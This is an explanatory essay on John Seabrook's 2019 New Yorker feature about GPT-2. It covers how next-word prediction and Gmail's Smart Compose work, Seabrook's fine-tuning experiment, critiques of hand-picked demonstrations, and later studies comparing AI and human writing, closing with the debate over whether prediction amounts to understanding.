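# John Seabrook's "The Next Word": GPT-2, machine writing and the staged release

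## The article, its readers and how GPT-2 predicts text

"The Next Word: Where will predictive text take us?" is a feature article by John Seabrook in *The New Yorker* of 14 October 2019. It is about software that writes by predicting the next word, mainly GPT-2. OpenAI, a San Francisco research company, had announced GPT-2 that February but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. GPT-2 is a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Most people already knew a modest form of the technique from the predictive text that phones and e-mail programs offer as they type. GPT-2 could continue a text for paragraphs, and Seabrook asked what that meant for people who write for a living.

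The magazine put the article online about a week before the date on the issue. By the morning of 8 October, members of the discussion site MetaFilter were discussing it in a thread, *The Quality of Mercy Is Not Strnen* (2019). OpenAI published the full GPT-2 four weeks later, on 5 November. This account of the article relies on other writers' published summaries and quotations, not on the magazine's own page.

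### How the article proceeds

Seabrook starts with an e-mail he was writing to his son. Gmail's Smart Compose feature, which Google had added in 2018, suggests a likely ending for the sentence in progress and inserts it if the user presses Tab. Seabrook had typed "I am p" and was about to write "pleased" when the software suggested "proud of you." It struck him that he did not say that enough. He pressed Tab and then felt uneasy, although the software had wrongly predicted his next word. "The creepy thing was that the machine was more thoughtful than I was," he wrote, in the passage that opens the MetaFilter thread.

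The fullest published summary of the article is by Ferrari (2019), in *Predictive text AI*, written for the translation firm cApStAn. From the e-mail, Seabrook moves on to GPT-2 and his trials of a version further trained on the magazine's archive. He was excited at first, then queasy. Towards the end he imagines a later model that can tell truth from fiction and reason about causes, a "Joycean superauthor" so captivating that people stop publishing. He gave GPT-2 that paragraph as a prompt, the text a model continues, and it produced "In a way, the humans would be making progress."

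The article explains a good deal in between. Simanaitis (2019), in *MACHINE LEARN THE NEW YORKER?*, quotes passages on the energy needed to train large neural networks, OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit, and how the number of connections in GPT-2 compares with the number in the brain. Seabrook connects the two halves of the article by describing GPT-2 as "a kind of supercharged version of Smart Compose," a phrase quoted on the research blog beSpacific.

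The online version also gave readers a demonstration. A note told them that at the end of every section they could read what an artificial intelligence had predicted would come next. They could click "Read Predicted Text" to reveal the prediction, then read on to compare it with what Seabrook had written.

### Who read it

The press had already covered GPT-2 heavily. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) came out on 14 February, the day of the announcement, and opened with a fictitious report of war between Russia and the United States that GPT-2 had generated. OpenAI had let the magazine try the tool. *The Guardian* ran a story the same day, and a Slashdot post about it, *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, drew 182 comments. *The Independent* published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*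 (Cockburn, 2019) a day later. Nearly all of this coverage was about fake news and danger. By August, as OpenAI noted in a six-month follow-up, the programmer Adam King had built Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type prompts into the smaller versions that the company had released.

GPT-2 had already been in the news, and curious readers could already try it, when Seabrook's article appeared. The article added a professional writer's long first-hand account, in a magazine whose readers do not all follow technology.

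MetaFilter members discussed GPT-2 both before and after the article, which allows a rough comparison. In February, a member posted OpenAI's announcement (latkes, 2019, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*), and the 41 comments focused on automated propaganda, telephone scams and whether withholding the model made sense. In the October thread, which had about thirty comments, people argued over whether human beings are themselves predictive text generators, and whether ready-made phrases make it harder to hear one's own voice. One commenter thought the success of such simple methods was "more of a surprising fact about human language than about the models." Another called the article "a slog for the most part" and liked only Seabrook's reflections on his own craft. The change of subject is what one would expect if the article had moved the conversation from security to writing,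 though this is a single forum with talkative members.

Later mentions of the article are scattered. In *GPT-2 and You*, his newsletter of 12 November, the historian Dan Cohen (2019) cited it as one case on a web "now filled with examples" of GPT-2's output. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who denied that GPT-2 understood anything, opened *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in The Gradient, by remarking that people had discussed the model "everywhere from The New Yorker to The Economist". He then disputed a statement that an OpenAI founder had made to Seabrook. In April 2021 Stephen Marche recalled Seabrook's "test drive" in an essay on GPT-2's successor, which The Teeming Brain excerpted.

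None of this measures the article's influence, since a reader could come to think differently about e-mail after finishing it and leave no record. These writers don't give a readership figure or report having changed a view or a plan because of the piece. Marche was writing for the same magazine, where colleagues could be expected to remember it. GPT-2 also became known in other ways. Marcus also mentions a podcast, an interview that *The Economist* conducted with the model, and AI Dungeon 2, a text-adventure game built on GPT-2 that was raising $16,000 a month from supporters. Nobody could say how much of the model's reputation came from Seabrook's article and how much from the game.

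### Predicting one token at a time

The simplest language model is a table of how often each word follows another. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, published a month after Seabrook's article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) recalls a program that a young researcher at the Santa Fe Institute wrote in the 1990s to invent paper titles in the style of the scientist Stuart Kauffman. The program built such a table from Kauffman's writing. In Mitchell's example sentence, "the" occurs five times, followed twice by "laws" and once each by "capacity", "new" and "emergence", so the table gives "laws" a probability of two in five after "the". By choosing each word this way, a program can produce "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve", which sounds like a real title but doesn't appear in the source. Because each choice depends only on the previous word, the text stops making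 sense after half a dozen words.

GPT-2 does the same job but can use much more of the preceding text. It reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and it can take up to 1,024 of them into account at once. A common word is usually a single token. The model can write words that have no token of their own, such as some rare names, by combining several tokens.

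Suppose a text consists of the tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$. The probability that the model gives to the whole text is the product of the probabilities that it gives to each token in turn, each conditional on everything before it:

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The probability of "proud of you" after "I am" is the product of three probabilities: that of "proud" after "I am", of "of" after "I am proud", and of "you" after "I am proud of". This formula holds for any text and any model, and the difficulty is in estimating each factor well.

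GPT-2 makes its predictions with a neural network, a large calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of real text and computes, at each position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program then calculates a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then repeats the process with more text. In Mitchell's example, the network should learn to give "starting" a high probability and "frisbee" a low one after the words "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble".

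The penalties over a whole document add up to minus the logarithm of the product above, so reducing the total penalty is the same as raising the probability of the training text. The penalty depends only on the probability the model assigned to what the writer typed next, not on whether the text is true or what the writer meant.

The program writes by running the trained network on a prompt and drawing one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the network assigns, so a token with a probability of 0.8 is drawn about eight times in ten. It adds that token to the text, runs the network again on the result, and draws another. It never revises earlier tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give a different continuation each time.

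### The "I am p" e-mail

Smart Compose uses the same sort of probabilities. According to Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, Google's engineers collected about eight billion English e-mails written by Gmail users, set a fifth aside for testing, and trained the system on the rest. If the user has stopped in the middle of a word, the system first considers only words that fit the letters already typed. It then uses beam search, extending the most promising candidates one word at a time and keeping a short list of the best. It scores each finished phrase by its average log probability per word and shows the user only the top phrase, and only if its score clears a threshold.

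Nobody outside Google can know the numbers behind Seabrook's suggestion. The numbers below are invented to show how the procedure could produce "proud of you" when the writer had "pleased" in mind. The first column of figures gives each first word's probability among words that begin with "p".

| Candidate after "I am p" | First word | Second word | Third word | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
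| proud of you | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.227 |
| pleased to hear | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| pleased that you | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.029 |
| planning to come | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

As a single word, "proud" beats "pleased" by only three to two, but as a phrase it wins by more than six to one. This is because, in this example, people who write "proud" mostly continue with "of you", while people who write "pleased" continue in many different ways. A system that ranks phrases will therefore favour stock expressions. "Proud of you" is the best single guess, but it is probably wrong. Its probability is only 0.227, so about 77 of every hundred people who had typed "I am p" were about to write something else.

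Google's own tests show that this is normal. Chen and colleagues compared the suggestions of four candidate models with what people had written, counting only suggestions that cleared the confidence threshold. One-word suggestions matched about 85% of the time, but three-word suggestions, the length of "proud of you", matched only 40% to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

Seabrook joked that Smart Compose evidently took "proud of you" for the usual message from fathers in his state to their sons. In the published design, the system used the text typed so far, the subject line, the date and time, the user's locale (to tell American spelling from British) and, for replies, the previous e-mail. Chen and colleagues list no field for the recipient or the writer's family. They also removed greetings such as "Hi John" from the training messages and replaced personal names with placeholders.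 The subject line or an earlier message might have hinted at good news from a son, which would have influenced the suggestion. Otherwise, the suggestion reflected what Gmail users in general tend to type after those few letters.

There was one personal ingredient. For each user Google trained a small word-counting model on the mail that person had sent in recent months, and blended its probabilities with those of the general model:

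$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{global}}$$

In tests, accuracy peaked with $\alpha$ at 0.4. A father who often wrote "proud of you" would have been more likely to see the phrase suggested. Seabrook says he did not write it often, so it most likely came from the general model, and the thoughtfulness that unsettled him came from the strangers whose habits that model had averaged.

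An average can also be a poor guide to an individual. Chen and colleagues found that after "I am meeting an investor next week" their models suggested "Did you want to meet him", and after the same sentence about a nurse, "her". The statistics of the mail may well have supported both guesses, but either could still be wrong about the particular person. Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

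Seabrook accepted the wrong guess, so his son received words that Seabrook had not planned to write. *The Next Word* presents this as an anecdote, but later researchers studied the effect by experiment. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes a writing assistant modelled on Smart Compose. It suggested a continuation whenever a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, and the participant could accept it word by word with the Tab key. A model with a slant affected the views of the people who wrote with it. This effect goes well beyond one affectionate phrase, and it suggests that Seabrook was right to stop and look at what he had just done.

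### From Smart Compose to GPT-2

"Supercharged" is a fair description of GPT-2's size. Smart Compose had to respond to almost every keystroke, nine times out of ten within 60 milliseconds, so Google chose a fairly light design. The smallest version it tested with the subject line and previous e-mail as context had about 80 million parameters, while GPT-2's largest version has about 1.5 billion. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google's engineers had also tried for Smart Compose and found more accurate but too slow.

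The two programs also use their probabilities differently. Smart Compose looks for the likeliest phrase and shows nothing when its score is low, so it tends to produce pleasantries. GPT-2 usually draws at random from its probabilities and always continues. This makes its text more varied, but some sentences are implausible as a whole even though each word is plausible. When Cohen gave the full-size model the first two sentences of *Sense and Sensibility*, it wrote fluently about the Dashwoods' hospitality and then gave them "four children, namely, John, Sarah, John and Mary."

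Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper published with it. They built the model in four sizes. The smallest has 124 million parameters by the count now in use (the paper has 117 million), and they reserved the name GPT-2 for the largest. They wanted varied training text without the gibberish that fills much of the web, so they relied on users of the discussion site Reddit to select it. They collected pages linked in posts that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. That gave 45 million links. After they removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and anything linked after December 2017, slightly over 8 million documents remained, about 40 gigabytes of text. Mitchell converts this to 40 billion words, which is too many, because 40 gigabytes is 40 billion bytes and an English word takes up five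 or six bytes.

GPT-2 surprised researchers with how much it could do after such simple training. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had trained the model "simply to predict the next word". Yet GPT-2 could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate, all at a rudimentary level and without training for any of these tasks. On a set of conversational reading-comprehension questions, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had learned from more than 127,000 worked examples, none of which were used to train GPT-2.

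Radford and colleagues attribute this to the contents of the web. Among their training pages they found a sentence in which a man complains about the word "perfume" and adds that it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model will predict the word after "in French:" better if it has learned some French. Ordinary pages contain many other unintended examples, such as questions followed by answers and long passages followed by summaries, and a large enough network can reduce its prediction error by learning from them. Performance rose steadily with model size, and even the largest version had not learned all it could from the 40 gigabytes of text.

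These measurements covered whole test sets, whereas readers of *The New Yorker* saw one continuation for each section of the article, out of the unlimited number that the model could have generated. The linguist Mark Liberman objected to this in remarks quoted in New Savanna's *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]* (2019). He argued that people who want to show how good a system is pick its successes, and that it would be surprising if Seabrook had not done "a bit of this" with the predicted passages. Liberman had no evidence about Seabrook in particular, but others who demonstrated GPT-2 at the time did select its outputs. Mitchell ran a smaller version several times before it produced a coherent paragraph. According to Marcus, *The Economist* discarded four answers for every one it printed.

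## Training GPT-2 to imitate The New Yorker

ArtsJournal's short notice *A.I. Software Is Learning To Write Prose* (2019) reports that Seabrook and a computer scientist fed GPT-2 the entire nonfiction archive of *The New Yorker*, then gave it the opening of a real article from the magazine and asked it to complete the piece. Ferrari adds that the archive was used only for this experiment. Marche, in the essay excerpted by The Teeming Brain, gives a parameter count that matches the full-size version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding.

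### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers call this procedure fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text. The penalty and the adjustments work as they did in the original training, but the parameters start from the values they reached on web pages, instead of random ones, and the new text is all of one kind. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, fine-tuning starts from $\theta_{\text{web}}$ and reduces

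$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ now come from the archive. The model already has its English from the web. The archive raises the probability of the magazine's vocabulary, its sentence shapes and its ways of opening a paragraph.

*GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, a hobbyist's tutorial from the same year, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. After about an hour, the average penalty per token was 3.62, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 37. Much later in the run it was 2.21, or about one in nine. The program measured the penalty on the training poems, so some of the gain may be memorisation. The verse did get better, although one late sample repeated "With a love that never will" and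 close variants for dozens of lines.

In-context prompting puts instructions and examples in the text that the model is continuing, the $s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}$ in the formula, and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The effect lasts only while that text remains in the model's input. GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens is well under a thousand words of English, so prompting could show it at most a page or two of the magazine. The poetry tutorial gives another reason to prefer fine-tuning. Verse was probably a tiny part of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and a model given one opening line of a poem easily drifted into prose.

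In the archive experiment, the fine-tuned model also received the article's opening as a prompt. Ferrari reports that GPT-2 could pick up some of a prompt's style. A single continuation therefore can't show how much of the resemblance to The New Yorker came from fine-tuning on decades of the magazine and how much came from the prompt. Running the same opening through ordinary GPT-2 would help to separate the two influences.

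Fine-tuning aims to produce new sentences in the style of the training text, rather than copy that text word for word. But the procedure doesn't prevent copying, because a model that had memorised a passage would have a very low penalty on it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning recent models on novels could lead them to reproduce passages from other copyrighted books word for word, some of them longer than 460 words.

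### What the model wrote

Some of the output sounded right to Seabrook, but GPT-2 couldn't distinguish fiction from nonfiction. Ferrari reports that it also lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that an overcoat and a ship have different shapes. Seabrook thought the prose read "as though the writer had fallen asleep and was dreaming".

Training a model on an archive of carefully reported articles doesn't stop it from inventing facts, because training rewards it for predicting what a magazine fact looks like, such as a name, a date or a remark from a witness. When the model has to finish an article from its opening alone, it must supply names and dates without any reporting to draw on, so training on nonfiction can make its inventions look more like journalism.

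Seabrook felt queasy about the parts GPT-2 got right. He wrote that it hurt to see the rules of grammar and usage, which he had lived by as a writer, "mastered by an idiot savant that used math for words". A professional writer can laugh at a ship-shaped overcoat, but writing correct, fluent sentences was part of what Seabrook had spent his career learning to do.

### "Evaluation by demonstration"

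Liberman's complaint about hand-picked samples was part of a broader objection that experiences like this one are poor evidence. In the passage New Savanna quotes, he calls the method "evaluation by demonstration" and says AI researchers had learned to distrust it forty or fifty years earlier. He cites John Pierce, who associated such displays with "glamor and (self-) deceit" when writing about speech recognition in 1969.

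Besides objecting to cherry-picked successes, he says that people over-generalise from what a machine does and read human qualities into it. Either habit would make an impressive demonstration weak evidence, because readers could be impressed even if the system usually failed.

Cohen supports the point about readers in his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity, where he argued that people complete any text, however incoherent, by filling its gaps from their own experience and reading. This is an observation, not an experimental result, but Seabrook's own comparison fits it. Although the output had no writer, he described it as the work of one who had dozed off.

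The effect of selection is easier to quantify. Suppose one continuation in five is good enough to print. Someone who prints the first one has a 20% chance of printing a good one. Using the same model, someone who generates five, the ratio Marcus reported for *The Economist*'s interview, has about a 67% chance of getting at least one good one ($1 - 0.8^5$).

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) looked for this effect in GPT-2's poetry, using two experiments with a total of 830 participants. They report that participants could reliably detect the machine's poems when nobody had selected them, but not when a person had. This supports Liberman, though perhaps only slightly. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a later study of Czech poetry, describes the differences between the two conditions as small, and a small difference is enough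 to change whether a result counts as reliable detection.

Liberman only conjectured that Seabrook had selected his own samples, and the article gives some reason to doubt it, since a writer trying to make GPT-2 look good would probably have left out the overcoats. But the objection would hold even if Seabrook had printed the first continuation every time, because a few passages labelled as a machine's can't show how often the model succeeds or how it compares with a person doing the same job.

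A test that met the objection would need judges who don't know which texts a machine wrote, people writing to the same assignment as the machine, and a rule set in advance for choosing which of the machine's outputs to include.

### A blind test against trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon supplied most of this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Each assignment included twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain, which a language model had extracted from the author's published work. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 a passage.

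The team gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same assignments as prompts. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and paired each with a summary, so that the model learned to turn a summary into that author's prose. They excluded the passage that the writers were imitating from the training text.

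The 28 writers then judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. Judges saw a human passage and a machine passage, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and picked the closer imitation.

The team report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If judges pick the AI passage with probability $p$, the odds of picking it are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds of picking the human passage are $(1-p)/p$. The ratio in this study divides the first by the second:

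$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

After fine-tuning, trained readers' ratio for style was 8.16, which means they picked the AI passage about 74% of the time. The ratio is the odds of picking the AI passage (0.74/0.26, or about 2.85) divided by the odds of not picking it (about 0.35), so it doesn't mean eight votes to one, which would be 89%. A ratio of 1 means an even split. The percentages below are calculated from the ratios in the same way.

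| Readers | Judging | AI with prompting | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General | Writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preferences. Their preference on quality is the least certain of the results after fine-tuning, because the 95% confidence interval for 1.87 runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or from about 52% to 63% of choices. The two columns also cover different authors, 50 in one and 30 in the other. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the same 30 authors under both methods, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices for 24 of them on quality and 29 on style.

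The size of the training set had almost no relation to the result across the 30 authors, even though the team could train on only two books by Tony Tulathimutte but 22 by Haruki Murakami. So the size of the *New Yorker* archive may not have helped Seabrook much. The archive also mixes many writers, which would pull a model towards a house style instead of one person's voice.

The study used a nearly fixed rule for choosing samples. Each fine-tuned model contributed one passage, and the team generated a replacement only in the rare cases where a passage repeated the original's wording or left out part of the required content. The team also had GPT-4o correct the fine-tuned output, with an instruction to fix grammar, awkward construction and "logical inconsistency", which would include an overcoat shaped like a ship. The readers were judging a fine-tuned model plus an automatic copy editor.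 This is a fair test of what the technology can deliver, but an easier one than GPT-2 faced in 2019.

In the experiment, the AI's imitations of Junot Díaz competed with graduate students' imitations, not with Díaz's own writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) explains that judges might have recognised the real passage or found it online. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces an interview with the novelist Vauhini Vara about the research, however, says that graduate students preferred AI imitations of writers such as Díaz "to the writers themselves". The result shows that a fine-tuned model can beat talented writers at paid pastiche, but not how it would compare with those writers' own best work.

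### How the writers took it

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports on the same experiment, with a smaller group of 131 general readers, so it isn't an independent replication. Trained judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures look more dramatic because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted each pair for whichever side won a majority of three trained judges, which magnifies any preference. If each judge independently has a 73.5% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two of the three will choose it about 82.7% of the time.

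The second paper adds the judges' reasons and interviews with 21 of the 28 writers. General readers tended to reward prose that was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. This suggests that general readers' scores partly reflected ease of reading, which may be why prompting alone satisfied them. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's point of view, imagery and over-explanation. General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality after fine-tuning was 0.12, compared with 0.67 for trained readers.

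Several of the writers reacted much as Seabrook had. One called the results "deeply distressing". Another went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third, who had believed AI could only recombine clichés, now saw "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony". Some began to value writing more as a way of thinking than for the finished sentences.

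These reactions are sincere, but the interviewers had encouraged them by selecting the examples. Before each interview the writer received fifteen pairs of passages: ten in which a judge had preferred AI to the writer's own work, and five in which the writer had preferred AI to a colleague's. No pair showed a preference for the human passage, although with prompting the trained judges had mostly chosen the humans. Liberman had warned about this kind of evidence, a demonstration with selected examples.

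### Longer texts and newer models

The experiment used 2024 models and passages of a page or two, and the assignment supplied the content, so a model could do well without inventing a plot or keeping one going.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, studied that harder task. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. A classifier that used only narrative choices, such as how the plot resolves and how often the story jumps in time, separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100, and did just as well after edits to the machine stories' style. The AI stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human stories left more moral ambiguity and varied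 more from one to the next. Imitating an author's sentences may therefore not change how a model tells a story. Russell and colleagues didn't ask which stories readers preferred, though, or fine-tune the models on particular authors.

Readers do seem to prefer newer models' writing. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in 60% to 63% of comparisons, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5 did first. The study also gives a reason not to replace human judges with automatic ones. Across all the models tested, an AI judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher overall score in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred that story only 55% of the time.

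Readers who aren't told who wrote a poem also have trouble spotting machine verse when the poems they see are chosen at random rather than hand-picked. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers each saw three human poems and three by a model. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human, about what guessing would produce.

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts, about thirty book pages. They struggled to identify the AI versions reliably but still preferred the human ones. The source text supplied the plot, as Chakrabarty's assignments did, so this preference points to a weakness in the AI's prose over longer passages. However, the group was small, and the translation system wasn't fine-tuned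 on one author.

Outside an experiment, readers often know or suspect who wrote a text. Chakrabarty and colleagues left open whether readers would still prefer AI writing if they were told its source. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made no reliable difference to how people rated short stories. Stories labeled as human-written averaged 4.72, those labeled as AI-written 4.52, and those without a label 4.37. Individual ratings varied so widely that a modest penalty for the AI label could have gone unnoticed.

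### The "superauthor"

Seabrook's "Joycean superauthor" would master every style and write both suspense novels and "massively researched biographies". The prediction about style now looks good, at least for short passages. Of the 30 author-specific models that Chakrabarty's team built, 28 won more than half of their comparisons on quality. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, whereas the writers in the study would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of steering and editing the raw text into a coherent book.

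The biographies are different because they depend on facts that stylistic training cannot supply. Seabrook saw this and gave his imaginary machine the ability to tell truth from fiction.

His idea that people would stop publishing assumed that machine-written books would win over human authors' current audience. Some readers are skipping books and getting fiction from chatbots instead. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined involved generating fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Novelists may end up competing with unpublished stories that readers generate for themselves, though chat records can't show whether those readers buy fewer novels as a result.

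## Whether predicting the next word amounts to understanding

GPT-2 was far from being Seabrook's superauthor. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told him that if a machine like GPT-2 had the data and computing power to "perfectly predict the next word," that "would be the ..." Marcus quoted the remark in his January 2020 essay for The Gradient and called it "fundamentally misguided."

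### A perfect predictor

Sutskever explained the idea in later interviews. A summary of one of them, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, which Spencer Greenberg released as a podcast in October 2022, gives the example of a mystery novel. Suppose the detective says "The murderer is" on the last page, and the next word is a name. Every suspect's name has appeared many times, so counting words is little help. A reader who has kept track of who was in the house, and who lied about it, is much more likely to predict the right name.

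The general argument is that predicting some next words well requires tracking what the text describes. A perfect predictor gets even those words right as often as possible, so it must do this tracking, or something else that works just as well on every text. If understanding a text consists of doing that sort of thing, the predictor understands the text.

"Perfect" can't mean naming every next word, since writers often don't know themselves what they will write next. Suppose that at some point in a text each possible word $w$ has a true probability $p(w)$ of coming next, and the model gives it $q(w)$. The average training penalty at that point is

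$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) = \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)}_{\text{unpredictability of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{the model's own error}}$$

Training cannot reduce the unpredictability of the text. A perfect predictor has no error of its own, which requires its probabilities to be exactly right at every point in every text. GPT-2 was far from that. Sutskever's claim was about a perfect predictor, so no mistake by GPT-2 could disprove it, and the claim did not imply that GPT-2 understood anything.

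The last step is the most open to doubt. A table listing the right probabilities after every possible text would also predict perfectly, but few people would say that a table understands. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander reads Marcus as making roughly this objection and replies that people's models of the world are messy too.

Nobody could build the table, though, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ openings of just twenty tokens. A real predictor has to generalise from its training text to text it has never processed. It might do this by building a model of the situation, or by relying on a huge collection of rules of thumb that usually give the same answer.

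### Marcus's reply

Marcus argued that comprehension is interpretation, and that prediction is only one component of it. People constantly understand words they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but they could still follow him.

Marcus's "summer's day" example shows that people can understand a word without predicting it. To refute Sutskever, he would need the reverse, a machine that predicts perfectly without understanding. A perfect predictor would also give "summer's day" a low probability, but its predictions for the rest of the sonnet would then have to take the comparison into account, which is close to what Marcus means by interpretation.

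Marcus tested GPT-2 itself. When his prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it answered "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Given the premises that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, it continued that "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019.

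The essay doesn't give the number of questions in the benchmark or a human score, so the figure is hard to interpret. The individual examples are weak evidence because GPT-2's continuations are random draws. Marcus noticed that its answers varied wildly between trials. It said that a man from Delphi most likely spoke Greek in one trial, Latin in the next, and then "Coptic Arabic". One draw can't show whether the model gave the right answer a probability of 60% or 6%. Still, the essay gives readers good reason not to trust GPT-2 with simple counting problems, such as the one about cookies.

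These failures don't refute Sutskever's argument about a perfect predictor, and the trophy example even supports it. The correct next word was "three". GPT-2 got it wrong, presumably because it wasn't keeping count, so its lack of understanding led to a wrong prediction.

Another of Marcus's tests raises a problem for the perfect predictor. GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus counted as a mistake. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, from June 2022, Alexander objected that native speakers don't tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English. "Spanish" is therefore a good guess at the writer's next word. Alexander was defending the model, but his point also implies that the likeliest next word can differ from the correct answer. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce errors and lies as often as people write them. It might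 need to know the truth to do this well, but it wouldn't reliably state it.

Sutskever gave a partial answer in March 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a network trained to predict text could surpass the people who wrote it. A good enough network could work out what an exceptionally wise person would say, even if no such person exists. Someone who knew how to ask could then get the truth from it.

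### Later models and the same questions

Alexander also tested an advanced version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got five to seven right, depending on how strict the marking was, including the prompts about the trophies and the cookies. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the models had improved but saw "zero qualitative change". His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model had got wrong, so he couldn't detect any that the newer model had got worse at. Since the outputs are random, a retest like that would tend to show some improvement even if nothing had changed. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that the next model, GPT-4, solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

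Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) ran a controlled test of this ability in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They generated short stories in which someone tidying a room moves objects between boxes, bags and drawers, then asked where one object had ended up. People answered 75.3% of the open questions correctly, with accuracy falling from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the most complicated ones they read. Two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes at any level of complexity. Replacing the objects' names with invented words ("kel" instead of "key") or absurd choices (a volcano) changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they weren't just guessing from where objects are usually kept.

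The people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, so this is a comparison with quick reading rather than careful study. The stories were also very short. Drożdż and Heilbron cite 2025 work by Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov in which much larger models did worse than people at finding plot holes.

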